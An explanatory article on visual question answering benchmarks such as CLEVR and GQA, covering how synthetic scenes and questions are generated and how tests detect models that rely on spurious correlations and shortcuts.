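# Benchmarks for compositional visual reasoning and robustness to spurious correlations

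## What a compositional test measures, and why a high score can mislead

Benchmarks for compositional visual reasoning use images and questions to test whether an AI system can combine what it knows in new ways. A system that has seen red cubes and blue spheres in training should recognise a blue cube. If it can find the object left of a cube and can name colours, it should be able to name that object's colour. Other benchmarks test robustness to spurious correlations, which are patterns that predict the answer in the training data but are not what makes the answer correct. The two subjects are closely related because a system can often get a compositional question right by following such a pattern, without combining anything.

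### The task and the models

Most of these benchmarks use visual question answering (VQA), a task set out by Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) in *VQA*. A system receives an image and a question about it in ordinary language, and must answer it correctly. Their dataset held about 250,000 images and 760,000 questions. Many of the correct answers are only a few words long, so a computer can grade the responses.

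Researchers usually treated VQA as a classification problem. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Teney et al., 2020) defines a model as a function f(q, v), where q is the question and v is a set of vectors that describe the image. The function outputs a score for every answer on a fixed list of a thousand or more. Training moves those scores towards P(answer | question, image), the probability of each answer given the question and the image. A model whose scores end up closer to P(answer | question) relies on the question alone, which works well on photographs when the answer to most "Is there a ...?" questions is "yes".

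Later benchmarks mostly test vision-language models, which learn from images and text together. The best-known dual encoder, CLIP (2021), uses one network to turn an image into a vector and another to turn a caption into a vector, then outputs the similarity between the two. *CLIP Is Shortsighted* (2026) describes training as raising the similarity of matching images and captions and lowering it for mismatched pairs in the same small batch. A dual encoder cannot answer a question on its own, so a tester gives it several captions and checks which one scores highest.

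A generative model writes its answer, so a tester can ask it a question directly. According to *Empirical Recipes for Efficient and Compact Vision-Language Models* (2026), recent generative models have converged on one design, in which an image encoder produces vectors and a large language model generates text with those vectors as part of its input.

### New combinations of familiar parts

Compositional generalisation, which some papers call systematicity, means handling new combinations of parts that each occurred in training. *Relational Structural Causal Models* (2026) notes that the field has no agreed definition and separates two cases. In the first, the arrangement of objects stays the same but their features combine in new ways, as when a blue cube replaces a red one. In the second, the set of objects changes, for example from two stacked blocks to three. A model that succeeds with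 new colours may still fail with a taller stack, so it matters which of the two a benchmark varies.

Models need this ability because any training set is a tiny and lopsided sample of what could occur, a point that *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) makes about modern vision systems in general. In the synthetic scenes that Johnson, Li and colleagues (2016) built for *CLEVR*, objects come in three shapes, two sizes, two materials and eight colours, which makes 96 kinds of object. There are about 75 million different collections of five such objects, even ignoring their positions. Photographs vary in far more than these four properties, so they allow many more combinations.

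A compositional test usually withholds some combinations from training. *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* (2026) reserves 20% of the possible combinations of object properties for testing and trains models on progressively smaller subsets of the rest. Every test object therefore combines familiar colours and shapes in a way the models have not seen.

Systematicity in this sense goes back to a 1988 cognitive science paper, *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, in which Fodor and Pylyshyn observed that nobody who knows English understands "John loves the girl" without also understanding "the girl loves John". Someone who had memorised a phrase book might understand only one, because any part of a phrase book can be learned without the rest. They made the same point about vision, arguing that an animal would be strange if it could learn to choose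 the picture with the square larger than the triangle, but never the one with the triangle larger than the square. They concluded that thoughts have reusable parts in a definite structure, and that neural networks could at best describe the machinery on which such a system runs.

A benchmark can contribute less to that argument than many papers suggest. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, point out that the 1988 challenge was to explain systematic behaviour, and that Fodor and Pylyshyn never denied that a network could produce it. They imagine a language with exactly four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A plain list of the four would pass any test of the language, but it wouldn't explain why all four are there. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) names the two sides of this distinction in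 its title. A benchmark score is evidence about behaviour. It can show that a system is unsystematic, but even a perfect score doesn't show how the system works inside.

A perfect score can be limited evidence even about behaviour, because the test may cover very few combinations. Goodale and Mascarenhas re-examined a network that Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni had reported in 2023 to be perfectly systematic. The network saw a few examples of what each invented word does, then had to translate strings of these words into rows of coloured discs. Goodale and Mascarenhas generated 100 new test strings from the same toy grammar and tried each one with every assignment of words to colours. The network was always right on 51 of the strings and always wrong on 25. It often failed on one string that differed by a single word from a string it had handled correctly in the original test. Goodale and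 Mascarenhas did not test people on the new strings, so we don't know how human performance would compare, although it would be surprising if people failed on the same strings.

### Spurious correlations and shortcuts

Clever Hans was a horse in the early 1900s who appeared to answer arithmetic questions. Careful observation showed that he was reacting to cues from the people watching him. Johnson and colleagues named CLEVR, pronounced "clever", after him, and a later benchmark, CLEVR-Hans, uses his full name.

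*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024) formally defines spurious correlations and shortcuts. A correlation is spurious if it links the answer to an input feature that is irrelevant to solving the task in the intended way. A model takes a shortcut when it bases its decisions on such a correlation. Finding a spurious correlation in the data therefore does not prove that any particular model uses it.

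One example is a set of photographs of landbirds and waterbirds. Waterbirds mostly appear in front of water, so a model can classify most of the pictures by the background, but it will then misclassify a landbird at the seaside. This correlation exists in the world, while others come from how someone gathered the data, as when a photographer's signature appears only on the waterbird pictures. Whether a feature is irrelevant depends on the task, since the background would be the right feature to use if the goal were to predict habitat.

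In the study of causation, a "confounder" is a common cause of two things, which makes them correlate even though neither causes the other. Papers on visual benchmarks often use the word for the feature that carries the spurious correlation, such as the background behind a bird. Steinmann and colleagues advise against this second use, but it is well established.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) give the general account of shortcut learning in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. In their toy example, a network learns to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these images, based on shape, location, or the number of white pixels,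 since the moons are smaller. A simple network learned the location rule, and its accuracy fell to chance when location no longer predicted the shape. Geirhos and colleagues use such cases to warn against confusing performance on a dataset with the ability the dataset is supposed to measure.

Ordinary training does not discourage shortcuts, because the training objective depends only on whether the output is right. A shortcut that gives right outputs does as well as the intended rule and is often easier to learn.

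### Why the test data must differ from the training data

Let S be a variable that records whether an example belongs to the training set or the test set. Most datasets assign examples at random. In that case, as Teney and colleagues formalise it,

P(answer | question, image, S = train) ≈ P(answer | question, image, S = test).

An in-distribution test, which draws its examples at random from the same data as the training set, is good at detecting a model that has memorised its training examples. It cannot reveal a shortcut that works in both sets, because the random draw copies the spurious correlation into the test set. Suppose that colour agrees with the correct answer in 99% of all examples. A rule that uses only colour will then score about 99% on both sets. The intended rule scores 100%, but a model's ordinary mistakes can easily hide a difference of one point.

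In an out-of-distribution test, S depends on the content of the examples. The designer splits the data so that the cue and the answer no longer go together in the test set, but the correct answer to any given question about an image stays the same. A model should therefore lose little accuracy if it has learned the intended rule, and a lot if it relies on the cue.

Coloured digits make the smallest worked example. MNIST is a standard collection of 70,000 small greyscale images of the handwritten digits 0 to 9. For the version that others call ColorMNIST, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Not to Learn*, gave each digit its own mean colour. They coloured every training image with a random shade close to the mean for its digit. For every test image they first picked one of the ten mean colours at random. The question is the same for every image (which digit is this?), so only the image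 matters. Say that the sevens are green, and that the shades of different digits do not overlap. Then

P(digit = 7 | colour = green, S = train) = 1

P(digit = 7 | colour = green, S = test) ≈ 1/10

A person who looks at the whole image would give the same answer in both sets, because a seven has the same shape in any colour.

Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting (2021), in *Right for the Right Concept*, trained a simple network with two convolutional layers on coloured digits, then tested it with the digits' colours shuffled or inverted. It scored 100% on the training set and 23% on the test set. One error shows why the network failed. It labelled a zero as a nine, and that zero had the colour of the nines in the training set. A heat map of the pixels that mattered most for the decision highlighted the digit itself, but it could not show whether the network used colour or shape, because both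 occupy the same pixels.

The network scored 23% on the recoloured digits, so it had probably learned a little about shape as well as colour. A rule that used colour alone would score about 10% if the digits were recoloured at random, and 0% if every digit took the colour of a different one. The 100% score was on images the network had trained on, so memorisation could in principle explain part of the fall.

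*Learning from Failure* (Nam et al., 2020) had already reported a cleaner comparison on its own coloured digits, using unbiased tests after both biased and unbiased training. A network trained on digits with unrelated colours named 96.4% of the test digits correctly, compared with 50.3% when colour was tied to digit in training. The paper then reversed the task, so that the network had to name the colour and the digit was the misleading cue. Accuracy was 99.97% after biased training and 100% after unbiased training. Colour and digit predicted each other in the biased training data, but the network used the correlation only to predict digit from colour, presumably because colour is easier to learn.

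More data of the same kind would not help, as Li and Vasconcelos (2019) argue in *REPAIR*, because the bias comes from how the data were produced. Changing the training method helps somewhat. In *Interpretations are useful*, Rieger and colleagues (2019) inverted the colours at test time and compared several methods. Their own method, which penalises a network for relying on features its designers know to be irrelevant, reached 31.0% accuracy, while two of the other three accuracies were 0.2%. These figures are not comparable with results on the Colored MNIST from Arjovsky and colleagues' *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), a different dataset that uses only red and green and sorts the digits into 0–4 and 5–9.

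An out-of-distribution test detects only the shortcuts that fail under its particular change in the data. In the example of the stars and moons, a test with randomly sized shapes would expose a model that counts white pixels, but a model that relies on location would still pass. A good score is therefore evidence against only one or a few shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues say a good test should have a clear shift between training and test data and a well-defined intended solution, and should be difficult for most current models. The last condition means that every benchmark eventually goes out of date, since a test that was hard for the models of 2020 may be of little use for evaluating later ones.

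### What a wrong answer can mean

To answer the question "What colour is the cylinder left of the cube that is behind the sphere?", a system has to find the sphere, then the cube behind it, then the cylinder to the left of that cube, and then report the cylinder's colour. If the right answer is green and the system answers "red", it may have misidentified an object, for instance by mistaking a red cube for a cylinder. It may have misunderstood the question and looked for a cylinder behind the sphere. Or it may have seen everything and understood the question, but lost track of the cube and reported the colour of the cylinder to the left of the sphere. Only the last is clearly a failure to combine steps, but the answer is "red" in all three cases.

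Johnson and colleagues built a new benchmark partly because, with photographs and free-form questions, nobody could tell whether a model was failing at recognition, at reasoning or for lack of common knowledge. They used plain geometric shapes to make perception easy, so that more of the errors would come from reasoning. With photographs, perception can fail in several ways. *From Seeing to Thinking* (2026) lists five kinds of perception error in its instructions for spotting them: wrong objects, wrong attributes such as colour or size, wrong spatial relations, wrong counts and misread text.

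A model can fail in the same ways and still give the right answer. *Do You See Me* (2025) manually checked the written reasoning of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model in its comparison, though now an old one. Of the responses with correct answers, 29.0% contained a visual perception error, and only 54.8% had no errors of any kind.

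## How synthetic scenes, questions and answers are generated

A computer program generated CLEVR's scenes, its nearly one million questions and their answers. For each image, the program samples a list of objects, renders them and keeps an exact record of the scene. It then picks a type of question, fills in the blanks to suit the scene, computes the answer from the record and chooses a wording.

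### Building the scene

The record is a scene graph, a list of the objects in an image with their properties and spatial relations. Johnson and colleagues sample one at random for each image. It contains three to ten objects, and each object gets a random position and one value for each of four properties:

- shape: cube, sphere or cylinder
- size: large or small
- material: shiny "metal" or matte "rubber"
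- colour: grey, red, blue, green, brown, purple, cyan or yellow

Blender, an open-source 3D graphics program, renders the scene graph as an image. The generator shifts the camera and lights slightly from image to image. It keeps objects from intersecting, ensures each is at least partly visible, and leaves a small margin between their centres so that it is clear which of two objects is further left.

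The four spatial relations are left, right, behind and in front. In ordinary English these words depend on viewpoint and context, and Johnson and colleagues found it hard to generate questions that respected this. They used a geometric definition instead. Let v be the direction in which the camera points, flattened onto the ground, and let p(A) be the position of object A on the ground. Then A is behind B if

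p(A) · v > p(B) · v

A is behind B if it lies further along v. The opposite direction gives "in front", and the directions at right angles to v give "left" and "right". Distance is not part of the definition, so a cylinder at the very back of the scene counts as left of a cube at the front if it is even slightly further left, although most people would say it is behind the cube.

### Writing questions as programs

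Every CLEVR question exists both as an English sentence and as a functional program, a chain of simple operations that a computer can run on the scene graph. Each operation accepts and returns particular types of data:

| Operation | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| `scene` | none | the set of all objects |
| `filter_size`, `filter_color`, `filter_material`, `filter_shape` | a set of objects and a value, such as "red" | the objects in the set that have that value |
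| `unique` | a set of objects | its only member, or an error if there isn't exactly one |
| `relate` | an object and a relation, such as "left" | the set of objects in that relation to it |
| `same_size`, `same_color` and so on | an object | the set of other objects with the same value |
| `AND`, `OR` | two sets of objects | their intersection or union |
| `count` | a set of objects | an integer |
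| `exist` | a set of objects | yes or no |
| `query_size`, `query_color` and so on | an object | the value of that property |
| `equal_integer`, `less_than`, `greater_than` | two integers | yes or no |
| `equal_size`, `equal_color` and so on | two values | yes or no |

The types determine which operations can follow each other. For instance, `query_color` needs a single object but a filter returns a set, so `unique` has to come between them. Programs can also branch. *A Neuro-Symbolic ASP Pipeline for Visual Question Answering* (Eiter, Higuera and colleagues, 2022) gives the program for "How many large things are either cyan metallic cylinders or yellow blocks?" One branch filters the scene for metal, then for cyan, then for cylinders. The other filters it for yellow and then for cubes. The program takes the union of the two results, keeps the large objects and counts them.

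These operations allow infinitely many programs, so Johnson and colleagues limited CLEVR to 90 question families. Each family has one program template with blanks and an average of four text templates that express the program in English. The researchers wrote one or two text templates for each family and collected more from crowd workers.

The generator's documentation, *CLEVR Question Generation*, describes one question family in full. It has nine blanks: the size, colour, material and shape of one object, the same four properties of a second object, and the relation between the two. All six of its wordings ask for the size of the second object. Most blanks may stay empty, and the generator then leaves the word out, or writes "thing" if the shape is missing. The second object's size has to stay empty, because a question like "What size is the big thing left of the sphere?" would contain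 its own answer.

### One question from start to finish

The example scene has four objects. "Across" is each object's position from left to right and "depth" is its distance from the camera, both in arbitrary units.

| Object | Size | Colour | Material | Shape | Across | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | large | red | metal | cube | 4 | 5 |
| B | large | blue | rubber | cube | 3 | 2 |
| C | small | green | metal | cylinder | 1 | 7 |
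| D | large | red | rubber | cylinder | 6 | 4 |

Suppose the generator picks the family just described. It fills in "red" and "cube" for the first object, "left" for the relation and "cylinder" for the second object, and leaves the other blanks empty. The question is "What size is the cylinder left of the red cube?", and the program runs like this:

| Step | Operation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `scene` | A, B, C, D |
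| 2 | `filter_color`: red | A, D |
| 3 | `filter_shape`: cube | A |
| 4 | `unique` | A |
| 5 | `relate`: left | B, C |
| 6 | `filter_shape`: cylinder | C |
| 7 | `unique` | C |
| 8 | `query_size` | small |

Finally, the generator chooses the wording. An early version of the question script, which Justin Johnson posted online, picks one of the family's text templates at random, keeps or drops optional words such as "that is", and swaps in synonyms, such as "block" for "cube" or "on the left side of" for "left of". The example could therefore be worded in 72 ways, including "How big is the cylinder that is on the left side of the red block?"

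Because every question comes with its program, researchers can compare a model's accuracy on questions that need a given operation with its accuracy on questions that don't. They still can't tell from a single wrong answer which step failed.

### Avoiding bad questions

Most ways of filling in the blanks produce an ill-posed or degenerate question. Johnson and colleagues call a question ill-posed if one of its descriptions doesn't match exactly one object. "What size is the cube left of the red cylinder?" is ill-posed in the scene above because A and B both fit, so `unique` returns an error. Such questions would make the answer key wrong. A question is degenerate if part of it is unnecessary, which would make the test easier than it looks. For example, the scene contains only one green cylinder, so a model can correctly answer "What size is the green cylinder left of the red cube?" while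 ignoring the cube and the relation.

Questions generated by a model can also be invalid, even when they are grammatical. *Learning by Asking Questions* (2017) trained a model to ask questions about CLEVR images and found that they can mention absent objects, give an object the wrong property or assume a relation that doesn't hold.

Filling in the blanks at random and discarding the failures would be too slow, because very few combinations work. In the example, a blank can stay empty, so there are three options for size, nine for colour, three for material and four for shape, which makes 324 descriptions of the first object. The second object has only 108, because its size must stay empty. With four possible relations, there are 324 × 4 × 108 = 139,968 ways to fill in the template. In the four-object scene, only 349 of them, or about one in 400, give a well-posed question in which the relation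 is needed. CLEVR's longest templates have 19 blanks, the number needed for a chain of three relations. Such a chain has more than 200 billion combinations.

The generator therefore uses depth-first search. It fills in the blanks in the order the program uses them, runs the unfinished program after each choice, and backs up as soon as a choice cannot lead to a valid question. Only 41 of the 324 descriptions of the first object match exactly one object in the example scene. The search drops the other 283 at once, without trying the 432 ways of completing each. It then tries only relations and descriptions that lead to exactly one second object.

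The early script was less strict about degenerate questions than about ill-posed ones. When it chose a relation and the description of the next object, the relation could fail to narrow down the possible objects in up to a tenth of the options. The final version may have used a different setting.

### Evening out the answers

All the questions in a family have similar wording, so if most of them had the same answer, a model could learn to give that answer without using the image. The generator reduces this risk by rejection sampling: it generates a candidate question, then keeps or discards it according to a rule.

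The early script counts how often each answer has occurred in a family. It discards a new question if the count for its answer is already more than 1.1 times the second-highest count. Suppose a family that asks about shape has so far produced 12 questions with the answer "cube", 10 with "sphere" and 7 with "cylinder". The next four candidates might go as follows:

| Answer to the new question | Counts so far (cube, sphere, cylinder) | Limit | Decision |
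|---|---|---|---|
| cube | 12, 10, 7 | 11.0 | discard |
| sphere | 12, 10, 7 | 11.0 | keep |
| cube | 12, 11, 7 | 12.1 | keep |
| cube | 13, 11, 7 | 12.1 | discard |

This rule only limits how much more often the most common answer appears than the second most common. Both could still appear far more often than "cylinder". That is unlikely for shapes, since the generator samples them at random. It is more likely for counting questions, whose possible answers run from 0 to 10, because a scene with at most ten objects will rarely contain eight that fit a description.

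The script's second check discards an answer once its count exceeds five times the median count. But the script treats the median as at least five, so an answer has to occur more than 25 times before the check applies. The counts also reset after every 250 images. With ten questions per image and 90 families, a family receives only about 28 questions between resets, so the check would almost never apply. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that their sampler only pushes the answers to counting questions towards an even distribution.

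### SHAPES, a smaller forerunner

A year before CLEVR, *Neural Module Networks* (2015) introduced SHAPES, a synthetic dataset for testing neural module networks, which are assembled for each question from smaller networks that each perform one operation. The images show simple arrangements of coloured shapes, and each question combines two to four properties, object types or relations, as in "Is there a red shape above a circle?"

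SHAPES has 244 different questions, compared with 853,554 in CLEVR. *Neural Module Networks* gives 15,616 as the number of images in SHAPES, while Johnson and colleagues give it as the number of questions. Kabir, Haque and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Visual Question Answering Datasets and Algorithms*, describe 64 images, each with the same 244 questions. Since 64 × 244 = 15,616, the figure probably counts image-question pairs.

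All answers in SHAPES are yes or no, a format intended to make guessing useless. However, the answers are not balanced, and always giving the more common one scores 63.0%. A conventional network scored only 65.3%, while the neural module network scored 90.6%. The neural module network also reached 89.7% on the longest questions after training only on shorter ones, so even this small dataset was enough to distinguish the two designs. *Neural Module Networks* describes success on SHAPES as necessary but not sufficient for robust VQA.

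### More realistic renderings

Johnson and colleagues published the code for CLEVR, so other researchers could change the look of the scenes and keep the rest of the method. *ClevrTex* (Karazija, Laina and Rupprecht, 2021) replaced the plain colours with 60 materials based on photographs, such as brickwork, fabric and forest floor, and applied them to the background as well as the objects. Some materials add bumps or holes to an object's surface. The dataset has 50,000 images, each showing three to ten objects. Every object is a cube, a sphere, a cylinder or a monkey's head.

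CLEVRTex also has versions that each isolate one difficulty. One puts textured objects on a plain background, and another puts plain objects on textured backgrounds. In a camouflage version, the objects and the background share the same material, so only lighting, shadows and perspective reveal the objects. A further test set uses 25 new materials and four new shapes. Karazija and colleagues wanted to test whether models can divide an image into objects, so they wrote no questions, but they released the full record of every scene. *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* later used CLEVR's method to generate questions for scenes in this style.

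Greff, Belletti and colleagues (2022) built Kubric, a general-purpose generator that combines Blender with a physics simulator. They used it to make MOVi, five sets of short videos lettered A to E. The objects in MOVi-A resemble those in CLEVR, and MOVi-B adds more shapes and colours. MOVi-C uses 3D scans of real objects in front of real-world backgrounds. The positions and movements are still artificial, and the exact contents of each frame are still known.

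### Generated questions about photographs

Hudson and Manning (2019), in *GQA*, generated questions about 113,018 photographs. Unlike scenes built by a program, photographs do not come with scene graphs, so they used those from Visual Genome, an earlier dataset that lists objects, properties and relations in free-form English. They reduced this language to a fixed vocabulary of 2,690 classes and removed relations that looked wrong or unnatural.

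Their generator has 524 question patterns. The researchers wrote 250 of them and derived the other 274 from questions people had written for the VQA dataset, by replacing particular words with blanks. The generator refers to an object with a simple phrase such as "the bear" if object detectors confirm that there is only one. Otherwise it adds a property or a relation, as in "the animal behind the tree". Nesting these phrases turns a simple pattern into a question that takes several steps to answer.

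Questions whose answer is "no" need something plausible that is missing from the picture. If a girl is eating cake, "Is the girl eating ice cream?" is a better test than "Is the girl eating a chair?" The generator chooses these decoys by how likely they are to occur with the subject and the other objects in the scene. It avoids decoys that are too close to the truth, such as orange for something pink.

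Whereas CLEVR aims for an even distribution of answers, GQA discards questions with common answers but keeps the answers in the same order of frequency, with limits on the ratio between neighbours in the ranking. In a simplified case where the only rule is that no answer may be more than three times as common as the next, a group of apple questions with 80 red, 15 green and 5 yellow answers would shrink to 45, 15 and 5. Red would still be the best guess, as it is in the real world, but it would be right less often. Balancing and filtering reduced GQA from 22 million questions to 1.7 million.

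GQA's answer key is less reliable than CLEVR's. A CLEVR scene graph lists every object in the image, but a photograph's scene graph may omit a bag that is there, so the key may give "no" for "Is there a bag?" when the correct answer is "yes". Plausible decoys make this error more likely. *VQA and Visual Reasoning* (Zakari, Owusu and colleagues, 2022) lists noisy annotations, odd wording and fairly common ambiguous questions among GQA's drawbacks.

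### Control, realism and what carries over

With synthetic scenes, researchers know exactly what each question requires and can change one thing at a time. But the scenes depict a limited world, and a system can master it without learning much that applies elsewhere. Johnson and colleagues wrote that accuracy on CLEVR is "not an end goal in itself", since a hand-built system with explicit knowledge of CLEVR's world might do well on the benchmark and fail in real-world settings. They recommended using CLEVR together with other VQA datasets.

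Eiter and colleagues later built something close to the system they had in mind. An object detector sorts each object into one of CLEVR's 96 kinds, and hand-written logical rules for the CLEVR operations compute the answer. The system receives each question's functional program, so it doesn't need to understand English. It also benefits from the ban on ill-posed questions. Suppose a scene contains one red cylinder, which the detector rates as more likely to be blue, and the question is "What shape is the red object?" Every CLEVR question has an answer, so the solver can infer that the cylinder must be red. This inference would be risky outside CLEVR, because people sometimes ask about things that aren't there, but it suited the researchers, who wanted to study reasoning with imperfect detectors.

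Hudson and Manning argue that CLEVR has so few types of object and property that a model can memorise every combination. A rough calculation supports this. If scenes contain six or seven objects on average, each of the 96 kinds of object appears more than 4,000 times in the 70,000 training images. The standard CLEVR test therefore contains new scenes and mostly new questions, but no new kinds of object.

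There is some evidence that results on CLEVR do not always carry over to richer images. Karazija and colleagues trained models to divide images into objects without labels, and measured how well the resulting regions overlapped with the true ones. The best model on CLEVR, a modified version of SPAIR, scored 66%. When trained on CLEVRTex, it scored 0% because it labelled everything as background. GNM, the runner-up on CLEVR, fell from 60% to 42% but was the best model on CLEVRTex. On special versions of CLEVRTex, the modified SPAIR scored 39% with textured objects on a plain background and 0% with plain objects on textured backgrounds, so textured backgrounds alone were enough to make it fail.

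Greff and colleagues found a similar decline on the MOVi videos, using a different measure of segmentation. The model SAVi scored 82.0% on MOVi-A, 61.5% on MOVi-B and 47.0% on MOVi-C, while SIMONe scored 61.8%, 30.7% and 19.8%. The scenes in MOVi-D and MOVi-E have up to 23 objects, only a few of which move, and in MOVi-E the camera moves too. SIMONe did better than SAVi on these two sets, scoring 34.1% and 34.9% compared with SAVi's 19.4% and 2.7%. None of these models answers questions, so the results are only indirect evidence about VQA.

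*Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* more directly compares an ordinary image encoding with an object-centric one, which represents an image as a set of vectors, ideally one for each object. It uses generated questions about three synthetic worlds, CLEVRTex, MOVi-C and Super-CLEVR. The table shows how many percentage points the object-centric encoding gained or lost on unseen combinations of properties, at the middle of three difficulty levels.

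| Network that answers the questions | CLEVRTex | Super-CLEVR | MOVi-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| smaller | +12.3 | +1.6 | +1.1 |
| larger | +3.0 | −2.2 | −0.4 |

With the smaller network, the object-centric encoding performs better in all three worlds, but its advantage is about ten times as large on CLEVRTex as on MOVi-C. With the larger network, which encoding performs better depends on the world. A study that used only CLEVRTex would have greatly overstated the object-centric encoding's advantage in the other worlds.

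The language of the questions can also cause problems for models. Johnson and colleagues tried an early type of module network that used hand-written rules to turn a question into a network layout. The rules were written for VQA, a dataset of people's questions about photographs. They produced no layout for 7.8% of a sample of VQA questions and for 28.9% of a sample from CLEVR, which has longer, generated questions about plain shapes.

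Hudson and Manning tested MAC, one of the best networks on CLEVR at the time, on GQA. It answered 54.1% of the questions correctly, compared with 89.3% for people. When trained only on GQA's generated questions, MAC scored 52.1% on VQA's human-written questions, compared with 68.3% when trained on VQA itself. When trained only on VQA, it scored 39.8% on GQA. Generated questions about photographs seem to be a reasonable substitute for human-written ones, but the experiment didn't test whether the same is true of questions about cubes and spheres.

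## Checking a generated test for remaining shortcuts

CLEVR's generator rejects degenerate questions and makes the distribution of answers more even, but a model may still be able to answer the remaining questions without the intended reasoning. Johnson and colleagues checked how much a question's wording reveals about its answer, and whether a model that uses the image can skip or simplify some of the reasoning steps.

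### Answering without the image

A question-only baseline is a model that answers without the image, so if it does better than chance, the wording of the questions or the mix of answers must contain clues to the correct answer. Johnson and colleagues used two. The simpler one always gives the most common training answer for each question type, such as counting or naming a colour. The other is a recurrent network that reads the question word by word and can learn subtler clues from the 700,000 training questions.

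Johnson, Hariharan and colleagues (2017) reran both baselines and published exact scores in *Inferring and Executing Programs for Visual Reasoning*. The table compares the baselines with people and with an attention model, a network that gives more weight to the image regions that seem relevant to the question. All figures are percentages of questions answered correctly.

| Type of question | Most common answer | Question-only network | Attention model | People |
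|---|---|---|---|---|
| What colour is this object? | 13.4 | 12.2 | 83.3 | 95.0 |
| Are these two objects the same colour? | 52.5 | 52.5 | 55.5 | 98.0 |
| Is there such an object? | 50.2 | 61.8 | 68.4 | 96.6 |
| How many are there? | 34.6 | 42.5 | 57.5 | 86.7 |
| Are there fewer of these than of those? | 51.6 | 73.2 | 74.9 | 87.0 |
| Are there equally many? | 51.4 | 63.0 | 56.8 | 79.0 |
| All questions | 42.1 | 47.0 | 69.8 | 92.6 |

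The question-only network stayed at chance on questions about colour, size, material and shape, so the balancing had worked for those. It did better than chance on existence questions, probably because it could use their length as a cue. A large red cube is rarer than a red cube, so a question with a longer description is more likely to have the answer "no". Balancing the answers within a question family does not remove this cue. Suppose a family has 50 short questions, 35 of them with the answer "yes", and 50 long ones, 35 of them with the answer "no". Half of all the answers are "yes", but a model that answers "yes" to short questions and "no" to long ones is right 70% of the time.

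Johnson and colleagues suspect a similar cue in questions that compare two numbers, because longer descriptions tend to fit fewer objects. The question-only network scored 73.2% on "fewer" questions. Counting questions have a different problem, because the generator could not fully balance their answers. Always giving the most common number scores 34.6%, but would score only 9% if the eleven possible answers were equally common.

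Comparing the attention model only with chance would overstate how much it gains from the image. It scored 57.5% on counting questions, just 15 points more than a network given only the question. On "fewer" questions the image added less than two points, and on "equally many" questions the attention model did worse than the question-only network.

A question-only baseline can reveal leaks in a test but can't rule them out, because a better text model might find cues that this one missed. Many recent benchmarks have no training data, so testers usually give the questions without the images to a language model that has already been trained. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, argue that this misses patterns a model could learn. They split a benchmark's test questions into five parts, train a text-only model on four and score it on the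 fifth, then repeat this with each of the other parts held out.

They tried this with the language model Qwen2-7B on two benchmarks whose questions come from templates. Its score rose from 24.7% to 42.7% on VSI-Bench, which has spatial questions about videos, and from 47.3% to 60.3% on CV-Bench. Some of the patterns are simple. More than half of VSI-Bench's counting questions have the answer "2", and the books are closer in 60 of the 64 CV-Bench questions that compare the distance of books and another object.

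The ordinary check would have missed much of this. Before the extra training, Qwen2-7B scored about the same on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions (25.5%) as on MMStar (24.2%), a benchmark whose designers selected questions that need the image. Training then raised its score by 13.6 points on the VSI-Bench questions and 5.4 points on MMStar.

Repairing such a benchmark can require removing many of its questions. Brown and colleagues used hand-written filters to remove 54% of the questions in VSI-Bench. A model they had fine-tuned on similar questions then scored 32.0% without video, down from 44.7%, and 48.7% with video, down from 57.1%. The gap widened from 12.4 to 16.7 points, whereas removing the same number of questions at random left it unchanged on average.

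### Questions that are shorter than they look

A model that uses the image may still ignore part of the question. To measure how much it could ignore, Johnson and colleagues defined the effective question as the shortest pruned version of a question's functional program that gives the same answer on the same image. They remove operations one at a time, starting with the earliest, and run the rest on the whole scene. Since a pruned program may no longer pick out a single object, they let `unique` pass on whatever set it receives and apply later operations to every object in the set.

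One example is the question "What color is the cube behind the cylinder?" The image shows, from front to back, a small brown cube, a grey cylinder and a large brown cube.

| Program | Operations | Objects whose colour it reports | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| scene → cylinder → unique → behind → cube → unique → colour | 7 | large cube | brown |
| scene → unique → behind → cube → unique → colour | 6 | large cube | brown |
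| scene → behind → cube → unique → colour | 5 | large cube | brown |
| scene → cube → unique → colour | 4 | both cubes | brown |
| scene → unique → colour | 3 | all three objects | brown and grey |

The last program gives a different answer, so the effective question is the four-operation one, "What color is the cube?" The original question is not degenerate, because the scene has two cubes and only the reference to the cylinder shows which one is meant. But both cubes are brown, so a model that picks the wrong one still gives the right answer. If the small cube were blue, the effective question would have five operations. A model would then need to find the cube behind something, but it could still ignore the cylinder.

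For questions that ask for an object's property, every model's accuracy fell as the effective question got longer, but not as the full program got longer. Johnson and colleagues conclude that models struggle with long chains of reasoning, and that the length of the full question hides this. Luck may also contribute, since a model can make several mistakes about the image and still be right when the effective question is short.

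CLEVRER, a successor to CLEVR that uses videos of colliding objects, has a similar weakness. Its counterfactual questions ask what would have happened without a particular object. *Attention over learned object embeddings enables complex visual reasoning* (2020) reports that about 47% of these questions concern an object that never hit anything, so a model can answer them from what actually happened. The paper's model, Aloe, scored 75% on counterfactual questions. It also did significantly better than chance on the harder ones, where the removed object had been in a collision, so it had not relied entirely on this shortcut.

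### Position in the image instead of spatial relations

Pruning cannot detect a model that replaces a step with an easier one. A model might treat "in front of the sphere" as "in the front half of the image", which often gives the right answer. Johnson and colleagues tested for this by changing the `relate` operation so that it ignores the object it receives and returns everything in the matching half of the image. If the changed program still gives the right answer, a model can answer the question without comparing the positions of two objects.

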